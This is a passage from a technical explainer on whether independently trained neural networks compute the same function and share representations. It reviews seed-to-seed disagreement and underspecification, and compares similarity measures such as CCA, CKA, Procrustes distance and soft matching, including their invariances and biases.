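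*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two training runs on CIFAR-10 disagree about as often as a single run makes a mistake, although the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. The two rates match because the runs are calibrated as a group, so if 30 percent of runs label certain images as cats, about 30 percent of those images are cats. Consider a task with two classes, cats and dogs, and the images that a share q of runs labels as cats. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). Because a share q of these images are cats, a single run labels a dog as a cat with probability q(1 − q) and a cat as a dog with probability (1 − q)q, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q).

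The equality does not always hold. In the table, the ResNet-50 runs were wrong on 24.1 percent of the images but disagreed on only 16.0 percent, and the gap was proportionally wider for BiT and BERT. In these cases, the runs shared the same wrong answers too often for the group to be calibrated. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also found some disagreement among correctly classified images, though less than among misclassified ones.

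Training runs can learn different functions even when they start from the same weights. Fort and colleagues found that repeating a run with the same starting weights and training batches gave exactly the same predictions on a TPU but not on a GPU, another kind of chip. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can cause as much variation as changing the seed, though the effect depended on the length of training.

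### Unfamiliar inputs

All the test sets so far came from the same source as the training data. Other inputs can reveal that networks with equal test scores have learned different rules.

In MNLI, a network can often get the right answer by assuming that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. McCoy and colleagues tested their 100 copies of BERT on HANS, a dataset that includes sentences for which such shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but their accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

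According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work divided the copies into a group that used syntax with some success and a group that treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. However, the copies' performance was reasonably consistent on five of the six main HANS categories.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The networks' failures vary from run to run because the data don't determine which rule they learn. If the training data instead favored a shortcut, every run should learn it and fail in the same way.

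Separately trained networks can have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images but differ more on distorted ones. Across 50 ResNet-50 runs, accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones.

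They also used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. Pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 50.9 percent of its images, compared with 24.5 percent of ImageNet images from the same classes. Part of the increase reflects lower accuracy, because the networks got only 25.9 percent of the ObjectNet images right. If their errors had been independent of each other, they would have disagreed on about 93 percent. But some runs were also systematically better than others on ObjectNet, by more than would be expected if each run's errors were independent from image to image. Jordan found the same kind of difference on ImageNet-Sketch, where he estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs at 0.257 percentage points, compared with 0.034 on the ordinary ImageNet test images.

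The HANS experiment was limited because its networks shared pretrained weights, but D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the correlation with human judgments was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all 100 networks. They then measured how strongly each network associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some networks relied on gender much more than others.

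Even the order of the training data can determine which rule a network learns. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes pretrained image networks that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. The two set-ups that generalized best each had five runs, which differed only in the order of the data. In each set-up, most runs did well on three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three.

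### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so comparing only the most likely token would discard most of the output. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare two models. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities, and it is zero if those probabilities are identical.

*PolyPythias* (2025) supplies ten training runs at each of five model sizes and reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on 4,662 tokens of text. At first, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. They became more alike until about step 256, while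 learning how frequent each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and moved apart, even though each was getting better at predicting the text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest size ended about as far apart as they had started.

By the end of training, models trained from different seeds agreed best on frequent tokens, on function words such as "the" and "of", and on tokens that were very easy to predict. On rare tokens they differed more than before training, but their earlier agreement only reflected that they had not yet learned anything.

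*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds for each of 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020. This is weaker evidence of a shared function, since two networks with the same score may fail on different sentences.

The PolyPythias models are tiny by current standards. Most of the evidence on larger models comes from comparing models that differ in size, training data or architecture as well as seed. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the seed, but they show how similar models' mistakes can be even without a common training procedure.

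Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA when they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best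 single model's 90.5 percent.

Models can share errors without reasoning alike. One wrong option may seem more plausible than the others, and where the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Faulty keys could also help explain why accurate models share more of their errors, because they make fewer real mistakes, so correct answers marked wrong make up more of their recorded errors. Two seeds of one large model would probably agree at least as much as models from different companies, but these studies did not test that.

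Separately trained networks therefore compute only approximately the same function. They agree most on clear inputs that resemble the training data and, in language models, on common words and predictable text. They agree less on borderline cases and rare words, and they can disagree badly on unfamiliar inputs when the training data does not settle which of several rules applies. A change of basis that preserves a network's function leaves its outputs unchanged, so it cannot explain these differences, and the networks must differ in some step of the computation itself.

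## What do rotation-invariant measures compare, and what do they discard?

Networks with somewhat different outputs could have very similar hidden layers. Researchers measure this similarity by running both networks on the same inputs and reducing the two sets of activations to a single score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists 36 such measures. The measures differ mainly in which changes to a representation leave the score the same.

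In the formulas below, X is an n × p matrix of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Y is the n × q matrix for a layer of the other network, given the same inputs. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean first, so that adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't affect the comparison. The norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

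### Measures that allow any linear map

A simple approach is to predict one layer from the other. Linear regression finds the matrix B that brings YB as close as possible to X, and the score is the share of X's variation that the prediction captures:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Applying an invertible linear map to Y doesn't change the score, because B can be any matrix and can therefore undo the map. Stretching X along one direction does change the score, because errors in that direction then count for more. The score also depends on which layer predicts which. If Y contains copies of all of X's neurons plus some unrelated ones, Y predicts X perfectly, but X does not predict all of Y.

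Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons whose correlation across the inputs is as high as possible. It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has one correlation for each neuron in the smaller layer. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. An invertible linear map of either layer doesn't change the score, because the same sums can be produced from the transformed neurons with different weights.

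CCA gives a direction with little variation as much weight as one with a lot, even though the first may be mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed SVCCA (singular vector CCA) in 2017. It finds each layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It then keeps just enough of the top components to cover a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 percent, and applies CCA to those. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect what SVCCA keeps, but stretching them along some directions can.

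Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore invertible linear maps because the next layer's weights can undo them. However, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any such measure becomes useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Suppose a score s(X, Z) doesn't change under invertible linear maps of X. Let X and Y both have n rows and p columns, with p at least n, and suppose that in neither matrix is any row a weighted sum of the others. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z:

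1. If p = n, both matrices are square and invertible. The matrix A = X⁻¹Y is then invertible too, and XA = Y.
2. If p is larger than n, add p − n rows to each matrix to make both square and invertible. The same formula gives an invertible A that turns the enlarged X into the enlarged Y. It therefore also turns the original n rows of X into those of Y.
3. The score doesn't change under A, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

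A trained layer and a layer of random numbers would therefore get the same score against any third layer. (Subtracting the averages makes the rows dependent, but the same argument then holds with n − 1 or more neurons.) Regression has the same problem because a weighted sum of n independent neurons can fit any n values exactly.

Image classifiers often reach this limit. A layer with 64 channels at each position of a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 neurons, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) notes that canonical correlations are biased upward even below the limit, as the number of neurons approaches the number of inputs.

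Kornblith and colleagues' second objection concerns training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a layer would change how the network trains, but a fixed rotation would not if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. They concluded that a measure should ignore rotations and overall scale but not other invertible maps. Their argument about rotations applies to plain gradient descent but not to optimizers such as Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

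They also considered mutual information, which stays the same under every invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the information in the input. All the layers would therefore be equivalent by this measure, however much they had rearranged the inputs.

### Comparing pairs of inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, computes the similarity or distance between a network's representations of every pair of n inputs, giving an n × n matrix for each network. It then correlates the entries below the diagonals of the two matrices. Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiment did the same with Euclidean distances.

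Khosla and Williams list RSA among the rotation-invariant measures, but Klabunde and colleagues point out that its invariance depends on how it compares two inputs. Euclidean distances don't change under rotation. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the Pearson correlation across neurons, which can change because it subtracts the average over all neurons from each input's activations. Like LayerNorm, this subtraction singles out the direction in which all neurons are equal. Suppose two inputs have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their correlation is −1, because the first neuron is more active than the second for one input and less active for the other. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83) and (−1.41, 2.83). The second neuron is now more active for both inputs, so the correlation is +1.

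Linear CKA compares inner products. Entry (i, j) of XXᵀ is the inner product of inputs i and j in the first network, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives a large total if pairs of inputs with large inner products in one network also have large ones in the other. A short calculation turns this total into a different form:

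Σ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ(YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first step works because both matrices are symmetric, and the second because moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace. For the third, YᵀXXᵀY is YᵀX multiplied by its own transpose, and the diagonal of that product adds up the squared entries of YᵀX. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices puts the score between 0 and 1:

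CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. As well as comparing inner products between inputs, CKA therefore sums squared covariances over all pairs of neurons. Because the sum includes every pair, CKA doesn't need to match individual neurons across the networks. Replacing X with XQ, for any rotation Q, leaves XXᵀ and therefore the score unchanged.

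Kornblith and colleagues also showed how CKA relates to CCA. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component of X (up to a constant factor), and let uᵢ be the pattern of that component over the inputs, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. With ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ as the inner product of two patterns, the average squared canonical correlation, for p no larger than q, is Σ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²/p, while

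CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA resembles CCA with each component weighted by its variance. It keeps information about scale that CCA discards, but a few high-variance components can dominate the result.

Procrustes distance tests directly whether two layers are the same up to a rotation. It rotates one layer to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that remains:

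d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

Researchers usually scale both matrices to size 1 first so that overall scale doesn't matter. The smallest squared gap equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how much that matrix stretches along perpendicular directions. This formula also works for layers with different numbers of neurons. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so the largest ones count for more in CKA. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

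### An example with four inputs

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations X for four inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives a second network with activations Y of (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). In both networks, each activation vector has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with its opposite and 0 with the other two. The four entries of YᵀX are all 1.41 or −1.41, so their squares add up to 8. The Frobenius norms of XᵀX and YᵀY are both √8, so CKA is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. The Procrustes distance is 0, since rotating back by 45 degrees aligns the layers.

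The neurons, however, do not match. Each neuron in the first network responds to only two of the inputs, while each neuron in the second responds to all four. Every correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is 0.71 or −0.71, and the best pairing averages 0.71.

The next table adds two other copies of the first network, one with its neurons swapped and one with the first neuron's activation doubled. The Procrustes distances are for matrices scaled to size 1.

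| Second network | CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Average correlation, best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| First neuron doubled | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1 |

The first three scores are the same for the swapped and the rotated copy, so none of them can show whether a network has the same neurons in a new order or unrelated ones. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns that a high CKA between two layers of one network means they have similar geometry, not that the second is a copy of the first.

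The correlation is as high as 0.71 only because there are two neurons. If we randomly rotated a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, correlations between the original and rotated neurons would typically be about 0.1 in size, although the best pairing would include some higher ones.

### Matching neurons

To detect a difference in axes, a measure must change under rotation but not under permutation, since the order of neurons is arbitrary. Restricting the Procrustes problem to permutations gives the one-to-one matching distance:

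d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖, over all permutation matrices P

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, calls this Permutation Procrustes. A layer with 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ permutations, too many to try them all, but Khosla and Williams explain how to find the best one efficiently. The method allows each neuron to split its match among several partners, with the shares in every row and every column of P adding up to 1. At least one of the best solutions to this easier problem has no splitting, and that solution is the best permutation.

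One-to-one matching requires both layers to have the same number of neurons. When the sizes differ, researchers sometimes pair each neuron in X with its most correlated partner in Y and average the correlations. Li and colleagues used a version of this greedy method, which Khosla and Williams call semi-matching. Because several neurons can share a partner and others can be left out, a wide layer tends to score as similar to any layer it is compared with.

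Khosla and Williams give an example with three networks. X and Y have three neurons each, and no neuron in X is correlated with any in Y. Z has six neurons, one copy of each neuron in X and Y. The greedy score is 0 between X and Y, but 1 between X and Z and between Y and Z. Someone who saw only the last two scores might conclude that X and Y were the same. Requiring each neuron in X to have its own partner doesn't fix this, because the unmatched half of Z is still left out of the score.

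Their repair, soft matching, uses every neuron in both layers. They describe it as a transport problem. Each of the p neurons in X is a warehouse that holds 1/p units of goods, and each of the q neurons in Y is a warehouse that needs 1/q units. A transport plan P lists how much goes from each sender i to each receiver j. The soft matching distance uses the cheapest plan, where the cost of moving one unit is the squared distance between the two neurons' columns of activations, xᵢ and yⱼ:

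d(X, Y) = √(min Σ Pᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

The corresponding score uses the plan with the highest total correlation:

s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

In the example, each neuron in X has 1/3 of a unit to send, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The X neuron must send the other half to neurons it has no correlation with, so the score is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The score is the same in both directions, and when the layers are equally wide, it equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. The soft matching distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so it avoids the misleading result of the greedy method.

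This table shows which changes leave each score unchanged. Reordering the neurons has no effect on any of them.

| Measure | Rotation | Overall scaling | Positive rescaling of single neurons | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | If it keeps the same subspace | If it keeps the same subspace |
| Regression fit | Yes | Yes | Predicting layer only | Predicting layer only |
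| RSA with Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA with Pearson correlation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | If scaled to size 1 first | No | No |
| Soft matching score | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The soft matching score is unchanged by permutation and positive rescaling, which are also the changes that a ReLU layer allows. A score that was also unchanged by rotation would be unchanged by every invertible linear map, because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, any invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling of the axes and another rotation. Their theorem would then apply to it. Godfrey and colleagues instead designed versions of CKA and Procrustes distance that are unchanged by the changes a ReLU layer allows.

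Showing that two networks have the same geometry in unrelated bases therefore takes two measurements. A rotation-invariant score must be high, and a matching score must be no higher than it would be after randomly rotating one layer.

### Known faults of CKA

With too few inputs, CKA can be high even for layers that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared random matrices, each with 1,024 rows. One had 1,024 columns, and the others had from 10 to 250,000. CKA rose with the number of columns, although all the numbers were independent. An approximation that they quote puts the score for two unrelated layers at about

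1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/p)(1 + (n + 1)/q))

For 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.01 if both layers have 10 neurons, 0.50 if both have 1,024, and 0.996 if both have 250,000. In a very wide random layer, any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the only large entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ are the inner products of inputs with themselves. These lie on the diagonal of each matrix, which makes the two matrices similar.

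One repair, the modified RV coefficient, sets both diagonals to zero. Debiased CKA also corrects how the matrices are centered. Both scores stayed near zero for random matrices. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a similar estimator to compute CKA in small batches when the activations for a whole dataset don't fit in memory.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the pictures, pairing a network's response to one with a brain's response to another, ordinary CKA barely fell, while debiased CKA fell to about zero. With the correct pairing, debiased CKA was small but positive in some brain regions. Most of the ordinary score therefore didn't depend on whether the network and the brain were responding to the same picture.

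Even without this bias, a score is stable only if it is computed on enough inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that linear CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

CKA can also change a great deal when a few inputs move. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues found that shifting a subset of the inputs can raise or lower the score at will without changing what the network does. In the four-input example, moving the input at (1, 0) to (10, 0) in a copy of the first network lowers the CKA between original and copy from 1 to 0.55, even though any straight line that separated this input from the other three still does.

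*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues that two representations should count as identical for classification if changing one into the other preserves the separations that classification depends on, and it offers a measure that is more stable than CKA under such changes. These changes can still alter the distances between inputs, so a low CKA score can reflect the geometry correctly without being evidence that the networks do different things.

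Strong components can hide differences in weaker ones. Suppose one network's layer varies along two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 3, and a second network's layer varies only along the first. The missing direction accounts for 8 percent of the first layer's variance, but CKA is still 0.996. The weighting also affects comparisons of brain recordings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that CKA gave more alignment than RSA in a higher visual region and less in early visual areas, although the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91.

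Irrelevant variation can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations with the same signal, one of which also contains strong noise in many directions. With a k-dimensional signal and n inputs, CKA falls to the order of √(k/n) or less. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/n) is roughly 0.1.

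Duplicated neurons can raise or lower CKA. Suppose two networks share one neuron, each also has one neuron of its own, and these three neurons are uncorrelated and have the same variance. CKA is then 0.5. If both networks contain k copies of the shared neuron, CKA becomes k²/(k² + 1), which is 0.9 for three copies and 0.99 for ten, even though the networks still have only one kind of neuron in common.

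Now suppose both networks contain the same two uncorrelated neurons, a and b, but the first has M copies of a and one of b, while the second has one copy of a and M of b. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), or about 0.2 for ten copies, even though each layer predicts the other perfectly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives the same formula for layers related by an invertible linear map, so a perfect linear match does not guarantee a high CKA. It proposes a corrected version in which each essential class of axes counts once, whatever its scale. Soft matching also gives a low score in this example, 2/(M + 1), or 0.18 for ten copies. Duplicating neurons need not change a network's function, so two networks could score low on both measures and still have identical outputs.

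### Do the scores track behaviour?

Nobody knows the true similarity of two hidden layers, so researchers can't check a similarity score directly. Instead, they test whether the scores agree with something they can observe. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether a measure could identify the corresponding layer in a second network with the same architecture. CKA did this far better than CCA on a small image classifier. But the test only requires a measure to rank layers correctly, which it could do even if its values were much too high.

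Comparing two networks' outputs is another way to check a similarity measure. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. But networks that behave alike can still have different representations, so a low similarity score for them doesn't show that the measure is faulty.

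*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested similarity measures against observable differences between networks. A good measure's score should change when directions that matter for the task are deleted, but it should not change too much when only the seed differs. Its scores should also track how differently networks perform on unfamiliar data. Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA did not track errors on unfamiliar data well.

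A possible explanation is that the measures differ in how they treat two layers that vary along the same directions but by different amounts. For such layers, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CCA gives a distance of zero however large these differences are, as long as no singular value is zero. CKA depends on the squares of the singular values, so it responds mainly to the largest ones and can miss moderate changes in the rest.

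*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports a related weakness of CKA. The paper reset single layers of trained networks, either to their initial weights or to new random ones, and checked how well various measures predicted the resulting test accuracy. CKA could distinguish the two kinds of reset, but predicted accuracy less well than activation disagreement and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

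## How similar are trained networks once rotation is ignored?

Two networks trained on the same task usually get high rotation-invariant scores. Interpreting these scores requires a baseline, the score the networks would get if they had nothing relevant in common, and studies use different ones. One option is to shuffle the inputs of one network, as Murphy and colleagues did when they compared classifiers with brain scans. This is a weak baseline, because two layers that responded only to brightness would score above it. An untrained network provides a stricter baseline. Its layers already reflect the architecture and the statistics of the images, so only similarity beyond that can come from training.

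### Same architecture, different seeds

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, then ran their layer-matching test on them. Random guessing would find the corresponding layer about one time in ten.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1% |
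| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6% |
| CCA, plain correlations | 1.4% |

CCA did no better than chance on the image classifier, but all the measures beat chance on transformers, where every layer has the same width. CCA's poor results may therefore reflect the classifier's unequal layer widths more than differences between the trained networks.

Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of a layer in one copy and checked whether the inner products in the other copy had the same structure along them. The structure matched only along the largest components. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the two copies shared about ten directions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so much of what the copies shared may be how they separate the classes.

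Kornblith and colleagues found that copies of a network became more similar as they added channels, with CKA approaching 1 at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. Some of this increase could come from the width bias of ordinary CKA. That bias is probably smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, than for random numbers, but measuring it would require a comparison with shuffled images.

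CKA does not say how well a rotation would line up the layers. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, tested this directly with a method from brain imaging called the shared response model. In its simplest form, it looks for one rotation Qᵢ per network and a single shared matrix S that minimize

Σᵢ ‖XᵢQᵢ − S‖²

where Xᵢ holds network i's activations. If the networks have identical inner products, a perfect solution exists. To see why, write the first layer as X = UΣVᵀ, where U holds the patterns of its principal components over the inputs, Σ their sizes and V their directions in activation space. The inner products XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ depend only on U and Σ. A second layer of the same width with the same inner products can therefore be written as Y = UΣWᵀ, so Y = X(VWᵀ), and VWᵀ is a rotation.

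Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet18 networks on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the rotations on some images and tested them on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared matrix explained 91 percent of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 89 percent on CIFAR-100. It explained less in the early layers and in ResNet18.

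Lu and colleagues compared the aligned networks with the same networks before alignment, which showed no meaningful agreement. This baseline is weak because reordering a network's neurons would also destroy the agreement. A better baseline is the variance S would explain if the layers were unrelated. For fixed rotations, the best S is the average of the rotated layers, so with ten unrelated layers it would still explain about a tenth of the variance in each. The reported 91 percent is far above that. However, the result is just as consistent with networks that have the same neurons in a different order as with networks that have unrelated axes.

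### How large are the differences between seeds?

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier closely related to Kornblith and colleagues' classifier, on the same dataset, but emphasized the differences between trained copies. Their ten copies scored between 84.4 and 85.9 percent on the test images. For each layer, they compared two copies by RSA on 1,000 images and squared the correlation to get the share of variance the copies had in common.

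The copies were highly similar in the first layer, but their shared variance dropped to 44 percent by the last layer. In a second architecture it dropped to 71 percent, and in AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, to 62 percent. Copies that differed only in their starting weights diverged about as much as copies trained on entirely separate images of the same classes.

The 44 percent figure understates how similar the geometry is, for two reasons. It is the square of a correlation of 0.66, and squaring makes the number smaller. Mehrer and colleagues also measured distance by the Pearson correlation across neurons, which can change when the activations are rotated. When they used Euclidean distance, which is unaffected by rotation, the shared variance was 74 percent. They caution that Euclidean distance also reflects differences in the overall strength of the activations, which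 may hide finer disagreements.

The corresponding layer can be easy to find even when the copies differ this much, because the layer-matching test compares a layer only with the layers of another network. Mehrer and colleagues found that later layers were more similar to their neighbours in the same copy than to the corresponding layers in another copy. Such a layer can still be closer to the corresponding layer in another copy than to any other layer in that copy.

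The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual images rather than classes. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each class and compared the distances between the ten averages, last-layer agreement rose from 44 to 88 percent with correlation distance, and from 74 to 95 percent with Euclidean distance. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, because randomly assembled groups of images gave significantly lower agreement on average, with a 95 percent interval from 14 to 81 percent. Among images of the same class, agreement fell with depth about as much as it did overall.

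This makes sense because training requires the network to separate cats from trucks but leaves largely open how it arranges images of cats relative to each other. A high similarity score over a whole test set can therefore come largely from the labels, as in Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiment. Shuffling images only within their classes would be a more demanding baseline, since it would keep the class arrangement and remove everything else the networks share.

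The labels may also explain why similarity does not always fall with depth. In AlexNet, the shared variance was lowest in the first fully connected layer, then rose to 84 percent in the layer before the output. In the small networks that Lu and colleagues studied, rotation fitted the last of the three hidden layers best. Networks may become more alike again near the output because they all have to separate the same classes.

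Mehrer and colleagues also made the copies more alike by using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. At 60 percent dropout, the last-layer figure rose from 44 to 65 percent. Dropout pulled the networks' representations of images closer to their class averages, where the copies already agreed. At 80 percent dropout, the class averages became less consistent and the benefit shrank.

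### How much does each extra freedom buy?

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared permutations, rotations and unrestricted linear maps on the same networks. They trained two copies each of four image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) on CIFAR-100 and again on ImageNet. From each channel they took only the activation at the centre of the image. They fitted each kind of map on four fifths of the data and scored it by the correlation between the mapped activations and the other copy's activations on the remaining fifth.

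Replacing rotations with unrestricted linear maps raised the scores only modestly. A rotation can therefore align most of what a linear map can, which is good evidence that the copies share much of their geometry. The test may slightly underestimate what linear maps add, because a more flexible map is more likely to overfit the training images.

Permutations aligned the networks less well than rotations did. All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Kapoor and colleagues report that alignment stayed above 0.5 even in deep layers, but this can only apply to the looser maps, since permutation scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 in each network's worst layer. Allowing rotations therefore seems to improve alignment substantially in at least some deep layers.

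A permutation score can be well above zero even when the axes are unrelated, so Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one copy and matched the neurons again. The ranges below are for the networks trained on ImageNet and run from the lowest to the highest layer.

| Network | Original axes | After random rotation | Original above rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 10–202% |
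| ResNet50 | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 42–90% |

The percentages in the last column must be relative to the rotated score. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as drops caused by rotation, but a positive score can't drop by 202 percent and stay positive. In one layer of ResNet18, the original axes matched about three times as well as rotated ones.

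The rotated scores are surprisingly high, up to 0.739, probably because many neurons in a layer rise and fall together, for instance with brightness. If one such direction dominates, most neurons will partly follow it in any basis and correlate with most neurons in the other network. A permutation score of 0.7 by itself is therefore weak evidence that neurons match. Comparing it with the rotated score shows that these image classifiers share some of their axes. On CIFAR-100 the advantage of the original axes was smaller, ranging from slightly negative to 64 percent.

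Vision transformers gave a different result. In ViT-B/16, rotations again did nearly as well as linear maps, but random rotation left the permutation score about the same. Kapoor and colleagues recorded the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, after each layer. If they read it from the residual stream, as the description suggests, we would expect this result from the stream's symmetry. Of all the networks in the study, the vision transformers come closest to having the same geometry in unrelated bases.

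Kapoor and colleagues found the same order of scores when they fed sentences to two copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Rotations again scored close to linear maps. Alignment stayed high throughout the network, whereas in the image classifiers it declined with depth.

All these comparisons used few training runs. The error bars for the image classifiers measure variation between parts of the data, not how much the results would change with another pair of seeds.

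### When do networks become alike?

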